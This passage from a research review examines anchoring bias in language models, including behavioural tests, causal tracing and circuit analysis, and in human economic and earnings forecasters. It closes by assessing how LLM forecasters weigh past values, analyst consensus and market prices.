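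The formula for hints would lead us to expect that accuracy should not matter, because the weight given to a hint depends on how uncertain the estimator is, not on its error, which it can't know. The models treated the slot machine's number as a sensible estimator would treat a hint, giving it more weight when they were less sure, but they should have given it no weight at all.

Part of the link between a model's confidence and its resistance to anchoring may just be arithmetic. A model computes a score for each candidate and converts the scores into probabilities, and an equal change in the scores has less effect when one candidate is far ahead. If two candidates have equal scores, each has a probability of 50 percent, and raising one score by 1 raises that candidate's probability to 73 percent. If the other candidate starts 4 points ahead, it has a probability of 98 percent, and the same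 increase only lowers that to 95 percent. Confidence would therefore predict resistance even if the anchor changed the scores by the same amount every time. Low confidence would still be a useful warning sign, but the link would not be evidence that confident models handle irrelevant numbers any better.

Confidence seems to predict resistance to an anchor more reliably after further training. When Owusu and Feldman pooled the models of each type, confidence clearly predicted resistance in the instruction-tuned and distilled models but not in the base models. The link did exist within each base model, though it was only marginally significant in Qwen. The same probability apparently reflects a different level of confidence in each of the two base models.

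High anchors had a stronger effect than low anchors in Owusu and Feldman's study, but they may not have moved estimates further toward the anchor, because the study's measure, total variation distance, also counts changes away from it. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, high anchors moved the average estimate toward the anchor on 86 percent of the questions, while low anchors did so on only half, no more often than chance. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the shares were 78 percent for high anchors and 64 percent for low anchors.

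The matched control in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* produced a different result for one of these models, the instruction-tuned Llama. It moved toward the low anchor on 92 of 100 questions and toward the high anchor on only 65, and its average shift was also larger with low anchors. High anchors had the larger average effect in the other three models. The slot-machine sentence may have caused some of the original asymmetry, although the format also differed, since the models in the control chose a letter from a menu.

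Neither study adjusts for how far each anchor is from the model's unanchored estimate. One question has a true answer of 27 days and anchors of 15 and 49. If a model would have answered correctly without an anchor, the low anchor is 12 days from its estimate and the high anchor is 22 days from it. If many questions are like this, high anchors will seem stronger even when both kinds move estimates by the same fraction of the distance.

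### Which part of the prompt matters

Experiments on a model's answers alone cannot show how a number affects them. *Anchors in the Machine* also measures how much each part of the prompt contributes. It divides the prompt into four fields: a scene such as a roulette wheel stopping, a comparison question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor number. Each field can be present or absent, which makes 16 versions.

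The method measures the number's contribution by comparing the log-probability of a candidate answer with and without the number, for each of the eight combinations of the other fields. The average of these eight differences is called the Banzhaf value, after a measure of voting power. The paper calculates this value for every answer from 0 to 100 percent, averages the results, and compares the average for a high anchor with the average for a low one.

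The estimates of the six models (the largest was Llama-2-7B) typically differed by about 7 percentage points between the classic anchors of 10 and 65, compared with 20 in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. But the attribution often disagreed with the shift in the estimates. In GPT-Neo-125M, the estimate usually rose with the higher anchor while the number's measured contribution fell. The model had a negative sensitivity score, so the paper's ranking does not reliably show how strongly the models anchor.

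The averaging may partly explain the disagreement, because it gives the same weight to all 101 answers. If a high anchor makes answers near 65 percent more likely and answers near 10 percent less likely, the two changes can cancel out, giving an attribution of zero even though the estimate has clearly moved. The method also scores prompts with parts missing. Without the number, the prompt doesn't say where the roulette wheel landed and the comparison question is incomplete, and half of the versions don't ask for an estimate. Some of the measured contribution may be the model's reaction to broken text.

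This kind of attribution can show that including a number changes the probabilities of the answers, and by how much in a given set of prompts. It treats the model as a black box, as the paper acknowledges, so it can't show how the model processes the number internally.

### Tracing the number through the layers

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation, and revises that list in a series of layers. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, and feed-forward blocks process each position separately. Researchers can change activations at chosen points to test which ones affect the answer.

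Huang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, on ten questions for which the model had shown clear anchoring. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the normal prompt, anchor included, and the researchers store all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add noise to the important tokens, such as the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. This changes the answer.
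3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, for one token in one layer. The closer the model's probabilities return to those of the clean run, the more that activation matters.

The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and generally no more than the subject of the question. The model's first answer, on whether the true value was higher or lower than the anchor, hardly mattered. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning that it happens in the early layers, while the model is still combining tokens into meanings.

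However, the experiment may show when information about the anchor leaves its original position rather than where it influences the answer. Attention heads copy this information to later positions, including the one where the model produces its answer. After that, restoring the activation at the anchor's position no longer helps, even if the copied number still influences the answer in the last layers.

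It also used anchors in all ten questions, with no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the pattern is specific to anchoring or typical of how the model processes any number in a prompt. And the measure captures every change in the probabilities, not just changes toward the anchor.

Huang and colleagues see a partial analogy with selective accessibility, the theory that an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. The tracing results are compatible with that theory but don't test it, because they don't show whether a high anchor makes matching facts more available to the model. The researchers also found that the anchor appeared less often in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning on questions where it did not shift the model's answer. They suggest that other information dilutes the anchor's effect, though in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* longer reasoning did not reduce anchoring.

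### A circuit for anchoring

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, published in June 2026, provides the most detailed evidence from inside a model. It looks for a circuit, a small set of connections between components that is enough to reproduce the effect. The prompt contains the slot-machine sentence, a question and nine possible answers, which include the true value and both anchors. The model has to reply with a letter.

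The paper measures how far the correct option is ahead of the anchor option in the model's raw scores:

$$m = \text{score}(\text{correct option}) - \text{score}(\text{anchor option})$$

If *m* is lower with the number than with the X's, the number has made the anchor option more likely relative to the correct one. On average, *m* was lower with the number in all four models, but the size of the drop varied widely. In the base Llama model, low anchors reduced *m* by 0.12, which divides the odds of the correct option over the anchor option by about 1.1. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, high anchors reduced *m* by 7.1, which divides those odds by more than a thousand.

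The search for the circuit then has three steps. The first is to score each connection by combining how much its activity differs between the two prompts with how strongly that activity affects *m*. The second is to keep only the highest-scoring connections, for example the top 5 percent. The third is to run the prompt with the X's while replacing the activity of the remaining connections with their activity from the anchored prompt. If *m* stays at its unanchored value, the selected connections account for the whole effect, and the circuit scores 1. If *m* falls all the way to its anchored value, the circuit scores 0.

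With 5 percent of the connections, the circuits for high anchors scored between 0.86 and 1.07, while random sets of the same size scored about 0. The circuits for low anchors did less well, scoring from 0.92 in the base Qwen model down to 0.41 in the instruction-tuned Llama. Selecting connections worked better than selecting whole components, so there is probably no single part of the model that one could switch off to stop anchoring.

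These models use much of the same circuit to process low and high anchors. About two thirds of the selected connections were the same for both, and a circuit found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other, on average across circuits of different sizes. A method that stops high numbers from shifting the answers of one of these models might therefore also work for low numbers.

The circuit's location varies between model families. In Llama, the important connections start mostly in the earlier layers, which fits the tracing results of Huang and colleagues, who also used a Llama model. In Qwen, they are spread over the middle and later layers, so the claim that anchoring is shallow may hold only for Llama.

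Instruction tuning leaves the circuit in roughly the same layers but changes which connections matter most. For low anchors, the base Qwen model's own top 5 percent of connections scored 0.92, while the top 5 percent from its instruction-tuned version scored only 0.29 in the base model. The base model's top 5 percent scored 1.86 in the instruction-tuned version, far overshooting the target. Small circuits do not transfer reliably between the two versions, so anyone who removes anchoring from a base model would have to check again after further training.

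The circuit shows which connections carry the number's effect, but not what they compute. They might shift the model's estimate of the quantity, or they might do something simpler, such as favouring an option that repeats a number in the prompt. Testing the model with answer options that don't include the anchor would help to separate these possibilities.

The set of answer options clearly affects the results. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the estimate moved as expected, down after the low anchor and up after the high one, on 66 percent of questions with nine options but only 2 percent with two. With two options, high anchors on average pushed the estimate strongly downward, which neither simple copying nor an ordinary pull toward the anchor would produce. The score *m* is also an imperfect proxy for anchoring. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, changes in *m* after high anchors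 had a correlation of only 0.18 with the shifts in the estimate.

All of this internal evidence comes from open models with at most about 8 billion parameters. The methods require access to a model's probabilities or activations, which companies rarely provide for their strongest models, and they require more compute as models grow. Random numbers hardly changed the answers of GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Jhang's test, so these models may process such numbers differently from the smaller models.

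Even in the small models, nobody has yet compared the circuit for a useless number with the circuit for a useful one. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a reliable source in place of the slot machine. If the same connections carry both numbers, blocking them to keep the slot machine from misleading the model would also prevent the model from using a good forecast.

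## Anchoring in financial analysts and economic forecasters

Professional forecasters use informative anchors in their daily work, and their accuracy can be checked because surveys record their forecasts and the actual figures come out soon afterwards. An economist who predicts US retail sales for January already knows December's figure and should use it. Staying closer to that figure than the other available information warrants would be a mistake, called under-adjustment.

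### A test for under-adjustment

Two economists at the Federal Reserve Board found a way to test for this without knowing what information the forecasters had. Campbell and Sharpe (2009), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, treat a forecast as a weighted average:

$$F = \lambda E + (1-\lambda)A$$

Here *E* is the unbiased expectation, the best prediction from everything known at the time, and *A* is the previous value of the series. The forecast equals *E* when λ is 1 and lies too close to *A* when λ is below 1. *E* already gives *A* the weight it deserves, so a forecaster with a λ of 1 still uses the previous value, and 1 − λ is the extra weight placed on it.

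Nobody can observe *E*, but the actual figures should equal it on average. The average surprise (the actual figure minus the forecast) is therefore *E* − *F*. Solving the first equation for *E* and subtracting *F* gives

$$E - F = \frac{F-(1-\lambda)A}{\lambda} - F = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\,(F-A)$$

The expected surprise is thus γ(*F* − *A*), with γ = (1 − λ)/λ.

Suppose last month's value was 100, the best prediction for this month is 150, and λ is 0.8. The forecast is 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 100 = 140. Since γ is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the forecast is 40 above the previous value, the formula gives an expected surprise of 10, which matches the gap between 150 and 140. If the best prediction were 50, the forecast would be 60 and the expected surprise −10. Anchored forecasts are therefore too low when the series is about to rise and too high when it is about to fall, so the errors can average to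 zero over the years.

Campbell and Sharpe used past releases to estimate γ as the slope of a regression of the surprise on *F* − *A*. Both *F* and *A* are public before the release, so nobody should be able to use them to predict the error of a rational forecast, and the slope should be zero. A positive slope indicates anchoring, and the extra weight on the anchor is γ/(1 + γ).

### The weights in US forecasts

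The forecasts came from Money Market Services, a company that regularly polled forecasters about upcoming releases, and Campbell and Sharpe used the mean forecast as the consensus. They give the period as 1990 to 2006, although the individual series start between 1992 and 1996. They tried two anchors, the previous month's value and the average of the previous three months. For each series, the table shows the anchor that fitted better in their 2007 working paper.

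| Monthly release | Anchor | γ | Extra weight on the anchor | Share of the variance in surprises explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer confidence | Last month | 0.71 | 42% | 11.5% |
| New home sales | Last month | 0.53 | 35% | 4.9% |
| Durable goods orders | Three months | 0.49 | 33% | 13.3% |
| Retail sales without cars | Last month | 0.29 | 22% | 15.4% |
| Consumer prices | Three months | 0.26 | 21% | 15.4% |
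| Retail sales | Last month | 0.25 | 20% | 25.1% |
| Payroll employment | Three months | 0.25 | 20% | 3.4% |
| ISM manufacturing index | Last month | 0.22 | 18% | 1.3% |
| Industrial production | Last month | 0.14 | 12% | 7.3% |
| Core consumer prices | Last month | 0.04 | 4% | 0.2% |

All ten slopes are positive, and all but those for the ISM index and core consumer prices are statistically significant, though payroll employment only at the 10 percent level. Core prices are a poor test case because the consensus was 0.2 percent in 117 of 176 months, partly due to rounding. Picking the better-fitting anchor for each series makes the results look slightly stronger, but six of the ten slopes are still significant at the 1 percent level when last month's value is the only anchor used.

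Forecasters who were too timid, and always predicted something close to the long-run average, could also produce a positive slope. To check this, Campbell and Sharpe let the forecast and the anchor have separate coefficients. If forecasters were only timid, the forecast alone would matter, whereas their model requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. For consumer confidence, the estimates were 0.76 and −0.74. Only the estimates for core prices clearly violated the requirement. Leaving out months that followed an unusually large jump had little effect on most slopes, although the explained share for retail sales fell from 25 to 16 percent.

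### Bond traders seem to allow for it

If the consensus forecast is 140 and the released figure is 150, the figure surprises someone who took the consensus at face value, but not someone who knew about the bias and so expected 150. To test whether bond traders account for the bias, Campbell and Sharpe split each surprise into the part that anchoring predicts, γ(*F* − *A*), and the remainder. They measured how each part affected the yields of two-year and ten-year US government bonds between five minutes before the release and ten minutes after it.

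Bond yields reacted strongly to the unpredictable part of the surprises, but the predictable part had no significant effect for any release. For payroll employment, the release that moves bonds most, an unpredictable surprise of typical size raised the two-year yield by 6.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The estimate for a predictable surprise of the same size was 1.1 basis points.

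The prices appear to have been less anchored than the survey, but the evidence does not quite prove that traders corrected for the whole bias. The predictable part varies little, so its effect is hard to estimate, and the difference between the two effects was significant at the 10 percent level for only five of eight releases.

The stock market may be different, since Birz, Dutta and Yu (2015) concluded in *Exceeding Expectations* that stock investors do not account for the bias in macroeconomic forecasts. They also found that past announcements predict the errors in these forecasts, and that the forecasts are too low on average. The low average is a separate error, because anchoring in the form Campbell and Sharpe tested produces errors in both directions. The average surprises in Campbell and Sharpe's data were mostly close to zero.

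### Earnings forecasts and the industry median

Last month's figure is a good guide to this month's, so it is hard to say how much of its influence on a forecast is excessive. Cen, Hilary and Wei (2012), in *The Role of Anchoring Bias in the Equity Market*, chose an anchor that should matter much less, the median forecast of earnings per share in a company's industry. They propose that analysts stay too close to this median when they forecast the company's own earnings per share.

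Earnings per share depend on how many shares a company has. If a company splits each share in two, its earnings per share fall by half, even though its business hasn't changed. Knowing that the typical company in an industry earns $1.50 per share is therefore very little help in predicting what another company will earn per share.

Before their main tests, Cen and colleagues described two imaginary companies to six analysts at investment banks. The companies were identical except that one had 100,000 shares earning $0.10 each and the other had 1,000 shares earning $10 each. The industry's median earnings per share were about $1.50. Five of the six analysts thought the first company was more likely to double its earnings per share, and the same five thought the second was more likely to halve them. Both companies earn $10,000 in total, so the answers make sense only if the median matters.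 Six people is a very small sample, and the question may have led them to look for a difference.

For the main tests, a 2010 draft of the paper used US companies from 1983 to 2005, about 2,700 in an average month. It measures the distance from the anchor as

$$\text{CAF} = \frac{\text{company's forecast} - \text{industry median forecast}}{|\text{industry median forecast}|}$$

A company with a forecast of $3.00 in an industry with a median of $1.50 has a CAF of 1. Cen and colleagues sorted companies into fifths by this measure and compared the consensus forecast with actual earnings. The table shows forecast errors as a percentage of actual earnings, and a positive error means the forecast was too high. The last column is the monthly stock return adjusted for four standard factors (the overall market, company size, book-to-market ratio and momentum).

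| CAF | Error, all companies | Error, smallest fifth | Error, largest fifth | Adjusted monthly return, all companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 15.4% | 32.0% | 1.8% | −0.45% |
| Second | 7.2% | 22.9% | 0.5% | −0.09% |
| Middle | 3.6% | 10.7% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| Fourth | 2.6% | 7.2% | 0.6% | 0.19% |
| Highest | 2.6% | 6.8% | 0.2% | 0.31% |

Forecasts were much too high for companies far below the industry median, especially small ones. Anchoring alone would also make forecasts too low for companies far above the median, but no group in the table had forecasts that were too low. Analysts seem optimistic about nearly every company, and anchoring could at most explain why they are more optimistic about some than others.

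Part of the pattern could be arithmetic, because companies with low earnings per share will tend to have large percentage errors. An error of two cents is 20 percent of earnings of $0.10 but 0.4 percent of earnings of $5. Cen and colleagues report that their results hold when they divide the error by the share price instead, which makes this explanation less likely. Slow reaction to bad news is harder to rule out. A company whose business has just deteriorated will have low forecast earnings, and those forecasts will still be too high if analysts have not yet cut them far enough. The regressions control for recent stock returns and for the market's reaction to the latest earnings, but may not capture all the bad news.

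Evidence from stock splits partly avoids both problems. A two-for-one split halves both the forecast and the actual earnings per share, so the percentage error should stay the same unless the size of the number itself affects analysts' forecasts. Cen and colleagues compared companies that split their shares with similar companies that did not. After the split, forecasts for the companies that split were too high by an extra 1.7 percentage points. This extra error was 9.5 points in the lowest fifth of companies by CAF and about zero in the highest fifth. Anchoring would produce a larger effect at the low end, because a pull of a few cents toward the median is a larger share of low earnings. However, companies choose when to split, often after performing well, and analysts may take the split itself as a sign of confidence.

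Investors seem to have made the same mistake as the analysts. Buying the highest fifth and selling the lowest would have earned 0.76 percent a month after the four-factor adjustment, or about 9 percent a year. About 16 percent of the one-year return came in the three days around earnings announcements, which make up less than 5 percent of trading days. This suggests that the announcements corrected mistaken expectations, since compensation for risk should arrive more evenly. The returns are still weaker evidence of anchoring than the stock splits, because the adjustment does not cover profitability and companies with high earnings per share are probably more profitable on average.

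### Can efficient forecasts look anchored?

Hess and Orbe argue in *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts?* (2013) that the bias Campbell and Sharpe found is a statistical artifact. In their 2011 working paper, they first repeat the test on 23 US series, some going back to 1980. Sixteen series had significantly positive slopes, with extra weight on the anchor ranging from about 4 percent for factory orders to 48 percent for consumer confidence. The effect was not significant for payroll employment, unemployment, new home sales, personal income or the trade balance.

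The slopes for core consumer prices and construction spending were significantly negative, at −0.21 and −0.22, which is the opposite error, over-reaction. When the consensus for construction spending was one point above its recent average, the actual figure tended to be about 0.2 points below the consensus. Hess and Orbe see no plausible economic explanation for a negative slope, but forecasters who give too much weight to noisy news would produce one.

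Hess and Orbe's main objection is that analysts use more than the past values of a series. They also read other economic releases and the newspapers, which lets them predict changes that past values alone would not. Hess and Orbe split each slope into a part due to poor use of past values and a part connected with this additional information. The second part made up more than half of the slope in 11 of the 16 positive cases. They conclude that the test penalises analysts for being well informed.

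This conclusion does not follow from their result. Suppose past values point to 100 and other news adds 50. Analysts who use the news fully will forecast 150, and their average surprise will be zero. The slope in the test will also be zero, even though they have moved far from the anchor. If analysts add only 40, they will forecast 140, their average surprise will be 10, and the slope will be positive.

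The same is true of the formula in the working paper. Apart from a term that should be small, the part for additional information is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(e,Z)-\operatorname{Var}(Z)}{\operatorname{Var}(F-A)}$$

where *e* is the change that past values could not predict and *Z* is what analysts add to their forecast because of other news. If they use the news fully, *e* equals *Z* plus unpredictable noise. The covariance then equals the variance and the whole expression is zero. A positive value means that analysts should have added more, which is exactly what the anchoring model predicts.

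From the variances and the correlation in the working paper, we can calculate that each point analysts added to their consumer confidence forecasts because of other news went with a change of about 1.95 points in the actual figure. If the forecasts were efficient, that change would be 1 point.

The bond yields are also evidence against an artifact. If the consensus were efficient and traders shared it, all of the surprise would be new information to them, and yields would react equally to both of its parts.

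Hess and Orbe also compared analysts' forecasts with those of statistical models that use only past values. The analysts had smaller errors on all 23 series, and the difference was significant on 20. This shows that the analysts' additional information is valuable, but not that they use it fully, because a forecaster who uses only part of some important news can still beat a model that has none of it.

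Another result in the same paper is stronger evidence against a stable bias. Hess and Orbe used slopes estimated from the previous ten years to correct the next forecast, which significantly improved forecasts for only two of the 23 series and made them significantly worse for two. One reason is that the slopes changed a lot over time, ranging from −0.31 to 1.43 for consumer confidence. Another is that the possible gain is small. If anchoring explains 5 percent of the variance in surprises, even a perfect correction would reduce the typical error by only about 2.5 percent, which is hard to detect in monthly data. So the bias probably exists in many series, but forecasters at the time could hardly have measured it well enough to remove it.

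### Reputation and herding

Forecasters may publish less accurate forecasts than they could make, because being wrong alone may hurt their reputation more than being wrong along with everyone else. In a May 2007 revision of their paper, Campbell and Sharpe cite a model by Ottaviani and Sørensen in which forecasters can do best by underweighting their own information and overweighting what everyone already knows. If everyone knows last month's figure, this strategy leads to the same equation as anchoring, with the same γ. The published paper therefore leaves open whether anchoring or this strategy explains the results.

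Ordinary herding, where forecasters move toward each other, can't explain bias in the consensus forecast. Suppose three forecasters expect 140, 150 and 160, and each moves halfway to the average. They publish 145, 150 and 155, and the average is still 150. The consensus becomes biased only if the forecasters are all drawn toward some other number, such as last month's figure or an outdated consensus.

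Campbell and Sharpe could test whether their results depended on one kind of incentive, the way errors are penalised. Their regression assumes that forecasters try to minimise squared errors, which makes one large error much worse than several small ones. If the penalty only rises in proportion to the size of the error, forecasters should aim for the median outcome instead of the mean. A regression suited to that goal gave slopes that differed from the original ones by only 0.06 on average. This does not rule out a concern for reputation, which could make forecasters avoid standing out whatever the size of their errors.

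The bond yields don't show whether forecasters were mistaken or deliberately published biased forecasts for the sake of their reputations, because traders could have corrected for either. A better test would be to ask the same forecasters for a second, anonymous forecast and pay them only for accuracy. If the bias disappeared, reputation would be the likely cause.

Reputation is a less natural explanation for anchoring on the industry median, because an analyst seems unlikely to look foolish for predicting earnings of $10 per share for a company with few shares. Other incentives, such as staying on good terms with a company's managers, could explain why forecasts are too optimistic in general, but not why they become more optimistic after a stock split.

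### Slow and scattered information

A consensus forecast can look anchored even when every forecaster is honest and rational. Following the news takes time, and some forecasters may reasonably decide that a small gain in accuracy is not worth the time. In the earlier example, last month's figure was 100 and the latest news points to 150. If 80 percent of the forecasters have read the news and answer 150, while the rest repeat 100, the mean is 140. This is the same forecast as before, with the same expected surprise of 10, even though no forecaster blended the two numbers.

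The median can help detect this, since it would be 150 here and show no bias. Campbell and Sharpe found about the same results with medians as with means, and Hess and Orbe used medians throughout, so a minority of inattentive forecasters is unlikely to be the main cause of the bias.

Scattered information is harder to rule out. Suppose all forecasters follow the news, but each sees only a noisy piece of it. Each should then give that piece only partial weight and stay partly with last month's figure. If last month's figure was 100, their pieces average 150, and the right weight on each piece is 0.8, their forecasts will average 140. Most of the noise cancels out across many forecasters, so the average of their pieces is much more reliable than any one of them, but every forecaster has already discounted for noise. The consensus therefore reacts too little even though each forecaster has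 reacted correctly.

Only individual forecasts can separate scattered information from anchoring. If scattered information is the cause, what a forecaster knew should not predict their errors, whereas anchoring should leave each forecaster's own forecasts too close to the previous value. Campbell and Sharpe acknowledge that their results describe a representative forecaster and could hide large differences between individuals. The cause hardly matters to anyone using the consensus, since 140 is too low either way, but it matters a great deal for the claim that experts have the same bias as people who watched a wheel of fortune.

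### Field data and laboratory anchors

Forecast records cover people doing their own jobs over many years, with money and reputation at stake. They show how large the errors are in practice and whether prices reflect them, which is hard to test in a laboratory. A strong effect on an unfamiliar question about African countries is also weak evidence of how an economist will use last month's payroll figure. The records also include anchors that deserve some weight, as most numbers in a forecaster's work do.

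The weakness of studies based on forecast records is that nobody assigned the anchors at random. Whatever raised retail sales in December may also affect January. The experiment with German judges avoided this problem by varying only the prosecutor's demand. In forecast records, a number rarely changes without other things changing too. Stock splits come closest, since they change per-share figures without changing the business, but companies decide when to split their stock.

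The 42 percent weight for consumer confidence and the anchoring index of 0.4 to 0.6 in human experiments measure different things. Consumer confidence changes slowly, so a higher figure last month justifies a higher forecast. Suppose that, with all other news the same, a figure 10 points higher raises the best prediction by 9.6 points, which is roughly in line with the persistence that Campbell and Sharpe report. A forecaster who puts an extra weight of 42 percent on last month's figure would raise the forecast by 0.58 × 9.6 + 0.42 × 10, or about 9.8 points, which is only 0.2 points too much. If the anchor were a random number, the same weight and the same 10-point difference would raise the estimate by 4.2 points too much.

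In a slow-moving series, the mistake therefore consists almost entirely of giving too little weight to other news. If that news justifies changing the forecast by 10 points, the same forecaster changes it by only 5.8. An experiment on economists or language models would need to vary this news as well as last month's figure, because varying only last month's figure would reveal almost no error.

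## Model forecasts given a past value, a consensus or a market price

Last month's figure, a consensus and a market price are all evidence, so a language model given one should use it. Nobody knows in advance how much weight it deserves, but once the outcomes are known, the model's errors show whether its forecasts stayed too close to the number or moved too far from it.

### How to test the weight

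The test compares three forecasts of the same outcomes: the anchor alone, the model's forecast without the anchor, and the model's forecast with it. The forecast with the anchor uses the most information, so it should be the most accurate. It may tie with the anchor if the model has no information that the anchor doesn't already reflect.

Suppose a model's unaided forecasts are typically off by 20, the anchor is typically off by 10, and the two errors are independent. The best mixture gives the anchor 80 percent of the weight and is typically off by about 8.9. An equal mixture is off by about 11.2, so the model would have done better by copying the anchor. In a study that only compared forecasts with and without the anchor, the equal mixture would still look like a success, because its error is much smaller than that of the unaided forecasts.

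A model can also rely too much on the anchor and still beat both the anchor and its own unaided forecast. In the example, putting 95 percent of the weight on the anchor gives a typical error of about 9.6. We can detect this over-reliance with the slope from Campbell and Sharpe's regression, which is positive when a forecaster stays too close to the anchor and negative when the forecaster moves too far from it.

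The forecaster should have multiplied its distance from the anchor by 1 plus the slope. The model with 95 percent of the weight on the anchor moved 5 percent of the way toward its own estimate and should have moved 20 percent, four times as far, so its slope is 3. The equal mixture moved 50 percent of the way and should have moved 0.4 times as far, so its slope is −0.6.

None of the following studies reports the complete test, but some report enough for us to work out a missing part.

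### Past values

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest equivalent of Campbell and Sharpe's data for language models. In its benchmark, LiveMacroEval, models with web search estimate sixteen US economic indicators every hour until the official release. The models can find the previous figures online, but the benchmark does not vary those figures, so it does not measure how strongly they affect the estimates.

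GPT-5's written explanations suggest how a past value enters a forecast. In one, the model started from a first-quarter level of $24,066 billion and applied an annual growth rate of 1.3 percent to get $24,379 billion for the second quarter. It then cited mixed signals and lowered the forecast to $24,050 billion. The calculation wrongly applies a whole year's growth to one quarter (the correct result is about $24,144 billion), and the final forecast is almost the same as the first-quarter level. This looks like anchoring, but it is a single example, and a model's explanation may not describe how it arrived at the number.

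In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash play 30 traders who read a European Central Bank press conference and forecast interest rates. He used the spread of their forecasts to estimate how much rates would swing the next day. To test the effect of past values, he included the size of the swings before and after the three previous press conferences in one version of the prompt.

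On a subset of 90 press conferences, the past values reduced the average error from 4.5 to 3.3 basis points. The improvement was largest for ten-year rates, where the error fell from 7.0 to 4.1. However, the past values did not significantly improve the ranking of press conferences from calm to turbulent. They gave the model the usual size of the swings, but the transcript already indicated which ones would be larger than usual.

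The forecasts with past values clearly beat the unaided ones, but they weren't compared with the past values alone. Market volatility tends to persist, so the average of the last three swings might have done as well. The model may also have overcorrected in some cases. For two-year rates, it went from overestimating the swings by 2.0 basis points on average to underestimating them by 1.8. The set-up is also unusual for studying anchoring, because the model gave each trader one or two biases from a list that included anchoring.

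### The analysts' consensus

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, gave 13 open models the quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) of US companies and asked for next quarter's earnings per share. The full dataset has 45,964 filings from 2001 to 2024. In the direct version, the model gave its own forecast. In the anchored version, it gave only an adjustment, which a program added to the analysts' mean forecast.

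The share of model forecasts within the range of the analysts' forecasts rose from 41.1 percent in the direct version to 59.5 percent in the anchored version. The forecasts also became less accurate, with the mean absolute error against reported earnings rising by 10.8 (the paper does not state the unit). Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between similarity to the analysts' forecasts and accuracy.

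The result is weak evidence about how models weight a consensus, because the design imposes the anchor. Every anchored forecast starts at the analysts' mean, and the prompt tells the model to stay close to it unless the filing gives strong reasons to move. The direct version's prompt also shows the consensus and calls it an anchor, so it is not an unanchored control. The paper does not report the consensus's error, so neither comparison in the test is possible.

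The models probably didn't rely too much on the consensus either. The analysts' mean always lies inside the analysts' range, so if a model never adjusted it, all of its forecasts would fall inside the range. The models' adjustments put about 40 percent of the anchored forecasts outside it. Some of these adjustments may have been small, since the range is narrow when only one or two analysts follow a company.

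The increase in error is hard to explain without knowing the unit. The prompt let the models adjust the consensus by at most 3 in either direction. If the error is in the same unit and the models kept to the limit, the consensus must have been off by at least 7.8 more than the direct forecasts. That would be surprising, because even the strongest models' direct forecasts beat the median analyst on only 40 to 43 percent of filings. A few extreme filings may account for most of the extra error, since the share of forecasts that beat the median analyst hardly changed between the two versions.

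#### Do models copy the consensus when they can search for it?

Zhao and colleagues did not show the consensus to their models, but models with web search might find it and copy it. They tested this on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, using estimates for November 2025 to March 2026. They compared the estimates with the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of economists, and with the estimates that regional Federal Reserve banks publish. All three of their tests found no evidence of copying:

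- **Distance:** The models' last estimates before a release were typically 0.42 standard units from the Bloomberg consensus, where one unit is the usual size of a surprise for that indicator. The gap did not shrink as the release approached.
- **Joint changes:** For inflation and GDP, daily changes in the models' estimates had little correlation with changes in the economists' (the median size of the correlation was 0.11, and half of the correlations were negative).
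- **Timing:** GPT-5's largest changes did not cluster around the times when the Federal Reserve banks updated their estimates.

These tests can rule out simple copying of the consensus more easily than a partial pull toward it. If a model always moved halfway from its own estimate to the consensus, the remaining gap would not necessarily shrink before the release. The models also had limited access to the consensus, which Bloomberg distributes to paying subscribers. Websites that collect economists' forecasts made up only a small share of the sources GPT-5 cited.

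In a later trial from July to August 2026, a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent strayed too far from the consensus. Its estimates differed from the consensus by 0.97 units on average, while the actual figures differed by only 0.62. A good forecaster's estimates should differ from the consensus by less than the actual figures do, because part of every surprise is unpredictable. The agent was on the correct side of the consensus only 38 percent of the time. A team of agents that reconciled two independent estimates differed from the consensus by only 0.26 units and was on the correct side 54 percent of the time. The team did slightly better than the consensus on the benchmark's main score, and the single agent did worse.

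Two months contain few releases, so these percentages are uncertain. The single agent was not given the consensus, so its errors did not come from misjudging it. But they suggest that anchoring strongly on the consensus would have made its forecasts much more accurate.

### Market prices

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. A price of $0.55 for a contract that pays $1 implies a probability of about 55 percent. The studies below measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

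In an early experiment, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast. This improved the models' accuracy by 17 to 28 percent, but averaging the human and model forecasts worked better, so the models had not given the human median the best weight.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) ran a more complete comparison in *AIA Forecaster*. In their system, several agents search the news independently and another agent reconciles their forecasts. The researchers tested the system with and without news search and market prices on 76 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark.

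| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Model with price only | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search only | 0.085 |
| Model with search and price | 0.075 |

Without search, the model used the price, but its forecasts were less accurate than the price itself. With search, its forecasts beat both the price and its own unaided forecasts. Other systems have also done worse than a price they were given. Alur and colleagues point out that the best language model in the original ForecastBench study was given market prices and still scored 0.109 on these questions.

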